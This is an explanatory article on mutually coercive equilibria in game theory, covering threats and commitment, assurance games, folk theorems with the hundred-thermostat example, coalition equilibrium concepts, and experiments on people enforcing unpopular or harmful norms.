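# Mutually coercive equilibria: how agents come to threaten each other because each expects to be threatened

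## What a mutually coercive equilibrium is

In a mutually coercive equilibrium, two or more agents threaten each other, each only because it expects the others to threaten it. The situation is stable, but another stable situation, without threats, would leave all of them better off. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it bears on arms races, feuds, harsh social norms and hard bargaining. The agents need not be malicious or confused. Each may reason correctly from a true expectation, which is true because the others reason the same way.

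The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Each party acts mainly on what it expects the other to accept, and knows that the other does the same. A bargainer gives way because he thinks his opponent won't, and the opponent holds out because he thinks the bargainer will give way. In Schelling's words, "He thinks I will because he thinks I think he thinks so." If a whole range of prices would suit both sides better than no sale, then at any price in that range at least one party would have accepted a worse price, and the other knows it. The price therefore depends on the parties' expectations as well as their wants, and a threat is a way to change those expectations.

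### Threats, commitments and equilibria

A *threat* is a declared or understood policy of harming another agent unless it complies, where carrying out the harm would bring the threatener a loss or no direct gain. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, gives an example. Alice and Bob each start with $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells him she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

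Alice would gain nothing by pressing the button, so her threat is more than a warning. Schelling noted that a firm that promises to cut its price if a competitor does is only reporting what it would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour, like Alice, would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) called this a built-in implausibility, because the victim can see that the punishment would hurt the punisher. The threatener therefore has to find some way to make the threat believable. *Credible Threats* (2025) uses "threat" mainly for a message but notes that others use it for the harmful option itself, and Alice's case includes both.

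An agent's *best response* is the choice that gives it the most, given what it expects the others to do. If Bob is sure that Alice will press, his best response is to pay and keep 9,000 dollars. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. "Press unless paid" for Alice and "pay if threatened" for Bob form a Nash equilibrium. Alice ends with 11,000 dollars and Bob with 9,000, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* splits the concept into two requirements, that each player's action is optimal given that player's beliefs, and that the beliefs are correct. Bad equilibria are hard to escape because the players' beliefs are already correct, so no one will discover a mistake that leads them to change strategy.

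Now suppose Bob refuses. Alice can lose 500 dollars for nothing or let the matter drop. If she cares only about money, she lets it drop. According to *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), a paper on representing games as diagrams, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept to deal with threats that a rational player would never carry out. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which every threatened action would be worth carrying out if the moment came. Bob reasons backwards from Alice's last move and refuses to pay, and both keep their 10,000 dollars.

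Alice can make her threat credible with a *commitment*, a step that makes an agent's later action hard or impossible to change. If she wires the button to fire at noon unless the payment has arrived, and Bob knows it, he is back to choosing between 9,000 dollars and nothing. The wiring also changes their *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, from 10,000 dollars each to 9,500 for Alice and zero for Bob. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a mathematical study of cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, raises the worry that when threats have set the disagreement point, the agreement that follows may be a product of coercion, and rational agents might do well to refuse it.

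A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves no one worse off and at least one agent better off. If Bob has refused and noon is approaching, disconnecting the button is a Pareto improvement, because it saves Alice 500 dollars and Bob 10,000 dollars. The button may still stay connected. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment but disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different settlements.

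### A game between two villages

Two fishing villages share a bay. Before the season, each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to send out armed boats and threaten to cut the other's nets unless it hands over part of its catch. If neither threatens, they work the bay together and each gets a payoff of 4. If only one threatens, it takes part of the other's catch but loses the benefit of working together, so it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both threaten, each spends the season guarding its nets and gets 1. In each cell of the table below, village A's payoff comes first.

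| | B refrains | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A threatens** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Brian Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, derived the same four numbers by counting offspring in a model of mice living in haystacks. The numbers define an *assurance game*, in which each agent prefers restraint if the other is restrained and aggression if the other is aggressive. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone.

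It is a Nash equilibrium for both villages to refrain from threats, because a village that switched to threats alone would drop from 4 to 3. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both to threaten, because a village that stopped threatening alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both villages prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but once both are threatening, neither can reach it by changing only its own behavior.

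Which policy is better for village A depends on how likely it thinks B is to refrain. Call that probability *p*.

- Refraining brings A 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Threatening brings A 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average.

Refraining is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/2. This is the *belief threshold*, the probability of restraint by the other side above which restraint is an agent's own best response. (A further equilibrium exists on paper, in which each village tosses a fair coin, but the slightest change in either one's confidence tips both away from it.)

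Suppose armed boats now burn the houses of an unarmed village as well as taking its fish, so the victim gets −4 instead of 0. The stable outcomes don't change, because 4 still beats 3 and 1 still beats −4. But refraining now brings 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4, which exceeds 1 + 2*p* only when *p* > 5/6. A village that gives its neighbour a 70 per cent chance of refraining would refrain in the original game but arm in the new one, even though the payoffs from peace and from attacking are the same as before.

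In general, write R for the payoff from mutual restraint, T for the lone threatener's, P for mutual threats and S for the victim's. The threshold is

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what an agent loses by refraining when the other threatens, and R − T is what it loses by threatening when the other refrains. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* contains an extreme case, a game between two governments deciding whether to launch cyber-attacks on each other. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both equilibria, but attacking is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. This is possible only if R equals T, which puts the threshold at 1, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if each government is certain that the other will hold back.

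The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, held that the fear of being exploited, the S in the formula, is the strongest force behind mutual arming among states. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to go after the hare even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. Jervis also saw that reducing this fear makes cooperation easier. For example, he argued that a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country would make them more likely to stay, since nobody would have to rush to leave before the others for fear of being last and getting nothing.

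Ellsberg had made a related calculation for nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). His "critical risk" is the probability of being struck at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting, whereas the belief threshold is a probability of restraint. Ellsberg also treats the payoff from striking first as fixed.

Laboratory groups behave as if thresholds mattered. In experiments that Skyrms describes, subjects played the stag hunt repeatedly with randomly changing partners. Most began by hunting stag, but some groups then converged on all stag and others on all hare, depending on their starting mix. No one was threatening anyone in those games, so they are evidence about how groups settle into one of the two equilibria, not about coercion. They also don't show how a group that has settled on hare could leave it. Skyrms conceded that standard game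 theory offers little help with this, because each player would have to change its belief about the others, and the theory does not explain why it would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the stag hunt stops being a problem when the players move in turn and the later one can see what the earlier one did. If village A visibly leaves its weapons ashore, B gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by bringing its own, so B leaves them too. A can foresee this and go first without fear. But A must be sure of B's payoffs. If A suspects that B would get more from robbing an unarmed neighbour than from working with it, going first looks foolish again.

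### What does and does not count

A situation is a mutually coercive equilibrium if it meets three conditions. Each agent's threatening policy is a best response to the others' policies, it would not be a best response if the agent expected the others not to make threats, and there is a threat-free equilibrium that all the agents prefer. The armed villages meet these conditions, but changing a single payoff can produce a different problem.

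| Game | Both refrain | Lone threatener | Victim | Both threaten | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | both refrain, or both threaten |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | both threaten |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | −4 | one threatens, the other refrains |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the lone threatener gets 5, more than the 4 it would get from peace. Threatening now pays more whatever the other side does, 5 against 4 or 1 against 0, so there is no belief threshold. People confuse the two games because both can leave two armed villages with 1 each when they would prefer 4. The games differ in what a village would do if it were certain that its neighbour would refrain. In an assurance game it would disarm, so reassurance can work, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would attack, so only a change in the payoffs helps.

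Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Skyrms took a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for cheating a cooperator, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for being cheated, and gave each round a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. A player who cooperates until cheated, and never afterwards, then expects to earn 5 against a player with the same strategy and 1.5 against one who always cheats. A player who always cheats expects 4.5 against the conditional cooperator and 2.5 against another constant cheat. With these totals, the formula above gives a threshold of 2/3. Cheating is no longer always the better choice, but players still need enough trust in each other to cooperate.

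*Chicken* is a game in which each agent wants to stand firm if the other yields and to yield if the other stands firm. It is named after a contest between two drivers heading for each other, and the worst result for both is that neither yields. With the payoffs in the table, threatening is better only if *p* > 4/5, so an agent threatens when it is confident that the other will back down. Expecting a threat is a reason to threaten in an assurance game but a reason to yield in Chicken, which is why a driver gives way to one who visibly cannot stop. Mutual threats are therefore not an equilibrium in Chicken, at least between agents who do not randomise, because each would yield if it saw that the other was going to stand firm.

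One-sided extortion does not meet the definition for another reason. Alice threatens Bob to get the 1,000 dollars, not because she expects a threat from him, and she would be worse off without her button. Extortion can become mutual, though. Bob might build his own button as a deterrent, and according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, preparing a counterthreat may look just like preparing a threat. Alice then has a defensive reason to keep her button, whatever her original motive.

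Not every standoff is a trap. If each side would attack a defenceless neighbour, mutual deterrence may be the best stable outcome available, and giving up the threats would make things worse. It is hard to prove that a standoff is a mutually coercive equilibrium, because the claim depends on what the parties would do in circumstances that nobody has observed.

### What keeps mutual threats going

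In the simplest mechanism, each village arms because it fears becoming the other's victim, even if neither wants the other's fish. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this kind of fear could drive two rational players into war.

In larger groups, an agent may punish others because it fears being punished if it doesn't. A villager who would gladly overlook a neighbour's offence shuns him anyway, because the village shuns anyone who doesn't. This arrangement can survive even if every villager dislikes it. It depends on the villagers dealing with each other repeatedly. A family of results known as the folk theorems shows that repeated dealings can support a wide range of outcomes, including miserable ones.

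Agents may also rush to commit themselves first. As in the game of Chicken, an agent that is visibly committed leaves the other to give way, but if both commit before either learns of the other's move, they collide. Rushing can be an equilibrium if each agent would have been content to wait but expects the other not to, although the collision itself is not one, since each would have yielded had it known the other was committed.

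## The hundred-thermostat game

Repeated interaction can keep agents in a miserable state even when their interests don't conflict. In the hundred-thermostat game, a hundred prisoners sit in separate cages that share one climate. Each prisoner has a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in each ten-second round is the average of the hundred settings, in degrees Celsius. The prisoners' bodies repair themselves, so nobody can escape by dying. All hundred dials are set to 99, even though every prisoner wants the place as cool as possible and could cool it a little by turning down their own dial.

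The example comes from *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) by Jessica Taylor, who writes online as jessicata. All the prisoners follow the same rule, which tells them to choose 99 in the first round. In each later round, they all choose 100 if anyone set a dial below the number the rule required in the previous round, and 99 otherwise. If one prisoner turns a dial down to 30, the whole group gets ten seconds of slight relief, and then everyone chooses 100 in the next round.

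Many readers could not see why anyone would punish a prisoner for doing the others a favour by turning its dial down. Each prisoner turns its dial up to 100 because it expects the other 99 prisoners to do so, and because it expects another round at 100 if it doesn't. Carrying out the threat hurts the punishers too, since they sit in the same heat. All of them would prefer every dial to be at 30, and that outcome would also be stable. If they played only one round, each would choose 30 whatever the others did.

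### What the folk theorem allows

Folk theorems got their name because game theorists knew them long before anyone published them. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the basic version. If a game repeats forever and the players care enough about the future, any set of average payoffs that meets two conditions can arise in a Nash equilibrium.

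- *Feasibility*: the payoffs are ones that the game can produce, either in a single round or as an average over several different rounds.
- *Individual rationality*: each player gets more than its *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can.

In the proof, everyone plays whatever produces the target payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever, so a patient player will not deviate for the sake of one good round.

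In the thermostat game, the worst the others can do to a prisoner is to set their 99 dials to 100. The prisoner's best reply is 30, which makes the temperature (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3 degrees, so the others can't force a prisoner to endure more than that. The condition called "individual rationality" requires only that each prisoner do no worse than this. It is weaker than its name suggests, and allows a constant 99 as well as every other temperature from 30 up to 99.3.

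The prisoners must also not know when the game will end. If they did, they would all choose 30 in the last round, because no one could be punished afterward. The threat would then deter no one in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* give the general result that a game with only one equilibrium when played once has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium when played a known number of times.

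A speaker in Taylor's dialogue argues against punishment. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with cheats. Giving them a way to hurt each other while also hurting themselves lowers everyone's minmax payoff, which adds bad equilibria but no good ones. This is right for very patient players, but less patient ones may need a harsher penalty to keep them cooperating. In the discussion of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a post that explains the example again for puzzled readers, its author calls the theorems neutral because they guarantee an equilibrium at 31 degrees as well as one at 99.

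### Checking the punishment

To see whether the prisoners' threats would be worth carrying out, let δ be the weight a prisoner gives the next round relative to the present one, so a prisoner with δ = 1 cares about both equally. A prisoner might break the rule in two situations.

- In an ordinary round, turning down from 99 to 30 cools the room by 69/100 = 0.69 degrees. The next round is then at 100 instead of 99, which costs 1 degree.
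- In a punishment round, turning down from 100 to 30 cools the room by 0.70 degrees. The next round is again at 100 instead of 99, which costs 1 degree.

If δ is at least 0.70, a prisoner gains nothing by breaking the rule in either case. Longer plans don't help either, because in a game of this kind, if no single departure from a strategy ever helps, no series of departures does. For example, a prisoner who turns down to 30 and stays there gets one round at 98.31 degrees and then 99.3 forever, which is worse than a constant 99 for anyone that patient. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect.

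Prisoners need less patience to sustain a lower temperature. If they normally choose *x* degrees and punish with one round at 100, the rule holds as long as δ is at least 0.7/(100 − *x*). At 80 degrees, each prisoner needs to give the next round only 3.5 per cent as much weight as the current one.

Punishing forever fails the same test. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* uses a version in which everyone plays 99 until somebody departs from it, and 100 forever after. That is a Nash equilibrium for patient prisoners, since anyone who breaks the rule will face at least 99.3 degrees in every later round. But once somebody has broken it, each prisoner expects the others to play 100 whatever he does. No one has a reason to carry out the punishment, because a prisoner who turns his dial down instead can lower the temperature by 0.70 degrees and lose nothing.

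A commenter on that post concluded that adding a rule to punish non-punishers couldn't fix this, because no punishment can push anyone past 99.3. Taylor's one-round rule does fix it, because each refusal to punish delays the return to 99 by a round.

The check is needed because the general theory doesn't settle the matter. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a subgame-perfect folk theorem for two players, but for three or more they needed a condition called *full dimensionality*. It requires, roughly, that the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can reward one player for punishing another. The prisoners all feel the same temperature, so their payoffs always move together and the game fails this condition.

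Fudenberg and Maskin also gave an example in which the failure matters. Three players each choose one of two options, and all of them get 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are, because whenever they try to hold all three to 0 at once, at least one of them can gain by switching. The prisoners can all be punished at once, since a hundred dials at 100 is the worst that can happen to any of them. Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player method therefore works for a hundred prisoners. Everyone punishes everyone for a fixed number of rounds, which is one in Taylor's rule, and any refusal restarts the count.

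The equilibrium has a subtler weakness. As long as all the dials stay at 99, no one has to punish anybody, so a prisoner who had privately decided never to punish would do just as well as the rest. Many prisoners could gradually become unwilling to punish without anyone noticing, and the threat would then be empty. Occasional accidental changes to a dial would prevent this, because a prisoner who then stayed at 99 when the rule called for 100 would lower the temperature by a hundredth of a degree but bring on another round at 100.

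### Prisoners who never give in

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a follow-up post, gives another argument against the equilibrium. Suppose one prisoner sets its dial to 30 and leaves it there no matter what the others do. Every round then contains a violation, which makes the next one a punishment round. The penalty is already at its maximum, so the other prisoners can't be punished further for turning down their own dials. If a second prisoner also switches to 30, the temperature falls from 99.3 to 98.6, which is already better than the original 99. A third lowers it to 97.9. Each of the others has the same reason to follow, and the temperature falls to 30.

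The claim that 99 is an equilibrium still holds, because it takes the other prisoners' strategies as given, and a prisoner who holds out alone against 99 faithful punishers is 0.3 degrees worse off in every round after the first. But the equilibrium depends heavily on what the prisoners believe about each other. Suppose a prisoner thinks that either everyone will follow its example from the second round on or no one ever will. Holding out would then lead to 30 degrees if the others follow and 99.3 if they don't, so a patient prisoner should try it if it thinks the chance of success is more than about 1 in 230.

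The others need only a little doubt as well. Let *s* be the probability that somebody else will turn down their thermostat in the current punishment round. A prisoner who also turns down gains 0.70 degrees for certain, but causes an extra round at 100 only if nobody else turns down, which has probability 1 − *s*. If it cares about both rounds equally, it should turn down once *s* exceeds 0.3. If the 99 other prisoners act independently, a 0.36 per cent chance that each will turn down is enough.

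*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* then repairs the trap by grading the punishment. The prisoners start at 99 − *m* degrees, where *m* is the number of stubborn prisoners the arrangement is meant to withstand. In each later round, they expect 99 − *m* plus the number of dials that were not at the expected setting in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. With *m* = 10 they start at 89. One stubborn prisoner raises the expected setting to 90, two raise it to 91, and each further one makes things worse until more than ten have stopped obeying.

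The stubborn prisoners' own low settings don't make up for this. With ten of them fixed at 30, the other ninety set their dials to 99, and the average is 92.1, which is hotter than if no one had resisted. An eleventh stubborn prisoner raises the penalty to its maximum, and the arrangement collapses as before.

| Stubborn prisoners withstood (*m*) | Temperature if all obey | Temperature with *m* fixed at 30 | Lowest δ that keeps the rest obedient |
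|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 89 | 92.1 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 79 | 85.2 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 70 | 79.0 | 0.99 |

The last column rises because stubborn prisoners don't take part in the punishment. If thirty of them ignore the rule, the other seventy raise the average by only 0.70 degrees when each turns up by one degree, which is exactly how much a prisoner lowers it by turning down from 100 to 30. If more than thirty ignored the rule, the penalty would have to rise in bigger steps. So a trap of this kind can withstand quite a lot of resistance if it starts out less extreme.

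### When groups can act together

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from acting alone. A *strong Nash equilibrium*, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, also rules out gains for every member of a group that changes strategies together. The thermostat equilibrium at 99 degrees isn't strong, because two prisoners who permanently set their thermostats to 30 get 98.6 at worst. Lower temperatures require a bigger group. Even if no one else joins them, 29 prisoners can bring the temperature below 80, and 72 can bring it below 50. All hundred together can improve on any temperature above 30, so a strong Nash equilibrium is possible only at 30.

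It may be unfair to let a group commit to a permanent plan when no individual can. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study a concept they call *perfect coalitional equilibrium*, in which a group can agree only on what to do in the current round and must take the later consequences as given. Even a one-round agreement breaks the equilibrium at 99, because two prisoners who turn down their thermostats together cool the room by 1.38 degrees in that round and make it only 1 degree hotter in the next.

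The graded version with *m* = 10 is harder to break. Fully patient prisoners would need a one-round pact of at least nineteen, since the penalty can reach 11 degrees and each member of the pact lowers the temperature by only 0.59. A pact of all hundred would still succeed, and Ali and Liu's reasoning shows why no other punishment could stop it. Even in the worst equilibrium, the whole group could switch to the best outcome for one round. Whatever followed would also be an equilibrium, so it would be no worse than the one they left, and they would gain unless they were already at the best outcome. When interests coincide completely, only the efficient outcome, here 30 degrees, survives a pact of the whole group.

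In a companion note, *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, Ali and Liu (2026) proved that their concept allows exactly the same paths of play as a more cautious one that Joseph Greenberg proposed in 1989. In Greenberg's concept, a group deviates only if it would gain under every continuation that the accepted standard of behavior permits. So the escape doesn't depend on the deviating group being optimistic about what comes next.

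The equilibrium at 99 fails even if we exclude rebellions that some of the rebels would betray. Under *coalition-proof equilibrium*, a concept due to Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston, a group's deviation counts only if no smaller group inside it would want to deviate again. An agreement by all the prisoners to choose 30 for a round counts, because none of them can then do better in that round by choosing anything else.

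Complete agreement of interests matters a great deal. Ali and Liu compare two small games, one in which the players always get the same payoff and another in which a single outcome gives one player slightly more and the other slightly less. Only the best outcome survives in the first game, but patient players can again end up with almost nothing in the second. A group acts only if all its members gain, so a scheme can break up any group by punishing one member as if it had acted alone and leaving the rest unpunished. This is impossible when payoffs are always equal, because every punishment then falls equally on everyone.

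If each prisoner were affected very slightly more by their own dial than by anyone else's, Ali and Liu's theorem would again allow temperatures near 99, even with groups free to make one-round pacts, but only if the prisoners were extremely patient. A round at 30 degrees leaves each rebel 69 degrees better off than a round at 99, while the harshest punishment leaves the scapegoat only about 0.3 degrees a round worse off than a steady 99. Deterring a pact of the whole group would therefore take a δ of about 0.996 or more.

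None of this helps prisoners who cannot talk to each other. A theorist who adopts a concept that excludes the equilibrium at 99 is assuming that groups can find and coordinate on a joint move, which may be possible in some prisons but not in others.

### How a group could end up at 99 degrees

Taylor's example proves that a nearly worst-possible state can persist among agents who reason correctly and all want the same thing, but not that any group would ever get into that state. *Repeated Games* asks whether game theory loses "all predictive power" when folk theorems allow so many outcomes. In the thermostat game, the theorem allows a range of almost seventy degrees, and the prisoners' rationality doesn't narrow it.

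In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni thinks we go wrong by asking what would happen in equilibrium. He would ask instead what the agents are likely to believe about each other, and why, because an agent can't know what the others will do through rationality alone. He is writing about bargaining between advanced AI systems with conflicting preferences, which is a different problem from the prisoners', but this part of his argument applies to them too. A newcomer to the prison who had watched the others punish a dozen violations would have good reason to choose 99, while a hundred newcomers who had never seen a punishment would have no reason to expect one.

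A commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* simulated the game with agents that chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random number, or Taylor's rule. Each agent started with a random strategy and occasionally picked again, favouring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent settled on 30 within 10,000 steps. This is some evidence that simple learners don't end up in the bad equilibrium, but little evidence about how they would escape it, because they didn't start there. Another commenter asked how long an escape would take if they did. The first commenter replied with the line of code to change, but no result.

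Another comment suggests a more believable history. Perhaps the prison was once freezing, so a high setting helped everyone and the prisoners had reason to punish anyone who shirked. The prison then slowly warmed up while the prisoners had no way to discuss it, and they kept enforcing the rule after it stopped helping them. On this account, no one ever chose the bad equilibrium. The account also requires people to keep punishing those who won't punish, and experimenters have tested whether human groups do this.

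## Norms people enforce for fear of being punished

The prisoners at 99 degrees punish anyone who fails to punish, and human groups could in principle do the same. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this possibility in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They were working on a puzzle that Henrich and Boyd (2001) also describe. The punisher alone bears the burden of punishing a shirker, while everyone shares the benefit. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than the punishers, so punishment should stay rare. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, punishers in Boyd and Richerson's model also punish cooperators who don't punish. This keeps cooperation going, but it can keep any other behaviour going too.

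Suppose a village expects every household to hold a yearly feast that costs 10 coins and that nobody enjoys. If a household refuses, all the others must shun it, which costs each of them 1 coin and costs the offender 50. A household that skips the feast saves 10 coins and loses 50. The village also shuns any household that keeps trading with an offender, so a household that holds its feast but does this saves 1 coin and loses 50. Both calculations are the same whether the feast is useful, pointless or harmful to the village. As in the prison, nobody has to carry out the threat while everyone obeys.

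*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls it questionable whether real people punish non-punishers. Some institutions do require it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) gives the example of honour codes under which students are guilty if they fail to report a cheat, or fail to report another student who tolerated cheating. In cultures of honour, a man who doesn't avenge an insult gets a reputation as a coward, and his friends share the disgrace. These cases show that non-punishers are sometimes punished, but not that people dislike the rules they enforce.

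### Fines that make a group poorer

In a standard *public goods game*, players can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. Contributing makes the group richer but the contributor poorer. Players usually contribute more if they can fine each other. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues changed the game so that contributing did not benefit the group.

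In the experiment, 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 30 units a round and could contribute up to 20. In the harmful version, each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to every member of the group, including the contributor. The contributor therefore lost 0.8 units and the other three gained 0.6 between them, leaving the group 0.2 poorer. In a neutral version, each member got 0.25 units, so the group broke even. Players in half the groups could also pay 1 unit to fine another player 3.

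| Average contribution per round | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Harmful version | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the players who could impose fines, 72 per cent did so at least once, and the fines fell mostly on those who gave less than their partners. In the harmful version, the extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 of the 600 units they received over the whole game. The fines cost more, about 39 units per player, because groups handed out an average of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds and each point took a total of 4 units from the punisher and the target. A few very punitive groups raised the average number of points, since the median was 12.

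Abbink and colleagues tested whether a shared norm lay behind the fines by asking 115 other students to rate how appropriate each contribution in the harmful version would be. They paid the students for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what the students thought others approved of. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Some students first saw the record of a real game with fines, and those who saw more fining rated giving nothing as more inappropriate.

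The threat of fines can sustain a harmful practice, but the experiment doesn't show that people privately disliked it. Many players explained their fines by fairness, and a player who gives while others keep their money may sincerely feel cheated. Players also had no reason to fear punishment for failing to punish, because the software reshuffled their labels every round. The review *Punishment* notes that people in laboratory games will pay to punish even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the target again. Abbink and colleagues also tested whether the mere threat of a fine was enough to keep contributions high, but got no clear answer.

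Later work narrows the claim that punishment can stabilise anything. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title, and refusing to contribute in Abbink's game looks very much like defection. People might be less willing to pay to fine others for breaking a rule that didn't resemble generosity. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that inefficient contributions also rose when players could reward each other, so a wasteful custom doesn't always need a threat to sustain it.

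### Condemning people one agrees with

*False enforcement* is publicly enforcing a norm that one does not privately support. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) suggest in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people who go along with a group under pressure criticise dissenters because they worry that the group will otherwise think they are insincere.

In the first experiment, 52 undergraduates each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third held that wine mixed with vinegar. Each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, whom the computer had invented. These four praised one of the identical wines and rated the other below even the vinegar mixture. The student then rated the wines, and a fifth invented taster disagreed with the other four by rating the identical wines equally. Finally, half the students graded the other tasters' skill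 publicly, and half did so anonymously.

Twenty-seven students agreed with the majority that one of two identical wines was better. Some may have been sincere, since 11 other students preferred the wine that the majority had called worse. But the grades they gave suggest that many were not. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter above the conformists when their grades were anonymous, but below them when their grades were public. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

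The second experiment replaced the wine with a nonsensical passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, written to expose journals that would publish such things. The 76 students believed it was by a Harvard philosopher. On a scale where an A counts as 4, students who rated the passage privately gave it 1.56 on average, while those who rated it publicly, after seeing four others praise it, gave it 2.73. Students who had joined in the praise gave the lone critic about the same grade as everyone else in private, but a lower one in public.

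False enforcement impresses others only if they believe it is sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed how highly a person who had praised the passage in public really thought of it. The students' average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic a low grade, compared with 6.31 if the person had graded everyone alike. But false enforcement may not always be convincing. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) points to cases in which audiences are quick to suspect enforcers of hiding their own misconduct.

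The pressure in these experiments was mild, since the students feared only the low opinion of strangers and nobody told them they would suffer for sparing the dissenter. They also lost nothing by criticising him, whereas people who shun a neighbour or report a friend usually lose something. In a pilot with 18 participants, Willer and colleagues had the invented tasters praise vinegar wine, and the students refused to go along at all. So under light pressure, people seem to enforce a norm falsely only when they have some doubt about who is right. We can't tell from these experiments how much people would enforce against their convictions if the punishment were severe.

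### How a few believers can start a cascade

Someone has to be the first to enforce a rule that most people dislike. Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few *true believers* always obey the rule and press their neighbours to obey it. The other agents all dislike the rule to varying degrees, and none of them obeys it at the start.

Each disbeliever subtracts the share of its neighbours pressing against the rule from the share pressing for it. If this net pressure exceeds the strength of its own conviction, which is between 0 and 0.38, it obeys. It needs a further 0.125 of net pressure, equal to one neighbour in eight, before it presses others as well. This extra amount represents the burden of enforcing the rule.

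If three believers are next to each other, a disbeliever that borders all three feels a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. It will almost certainly obey, and if its conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of disbelievers, it will start to enforce the rule too. Its neighbours further out then come under pressure from three or more enforcers, and the rule spreads across the grid. Once everyone nearby obeys, the believers have no reason to keep enforcing the rule, so they stop. Even if the believers left, the disbelievers would go on enforcing it against each other.

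Five believers scattered at random among 995 disbelievers fail to get the disbelievers to enforce the rule. A disbeliever will usually meet at most one believer, and the pressure from one, 0.125, is too little to make it enforce the rule. If every agent can see the whole population, believers can't start enforcement either, unless they make up about a third of it. But if everyone in that population were already enforcing the rule, no one would stop, even with no believers at all.

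Adding opponents doesn't necessarily stop an unpopular rule from spreading. When Centola and colleagues matched the believers with an equal number of disbelievers who would never give in, the rule spread anyway. Replacing more than about 1 per cent of local ties with random ties to distant agents weakened the cascades, and replacing more than 10 per cent prevented them. A cascade needs neighbouring groups to overlap, so that several enforcers pressure the same person at once, and random ties reduce that overlap. Random ties also give each agent a more accurate picture of how few people support the rule.

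A norm can collapse because people start to believe in it. In one version of the simulation, agents who had enforced the rule for a long time gradually came to agree with it. They no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped pressuring their neighbours, and their new convictions were too weak to make them enforce the rule sincerely. The remaining disbelievers then felt less pressure. By step 80 everyone except the original believers was enforcing the rule, but by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to obey it.

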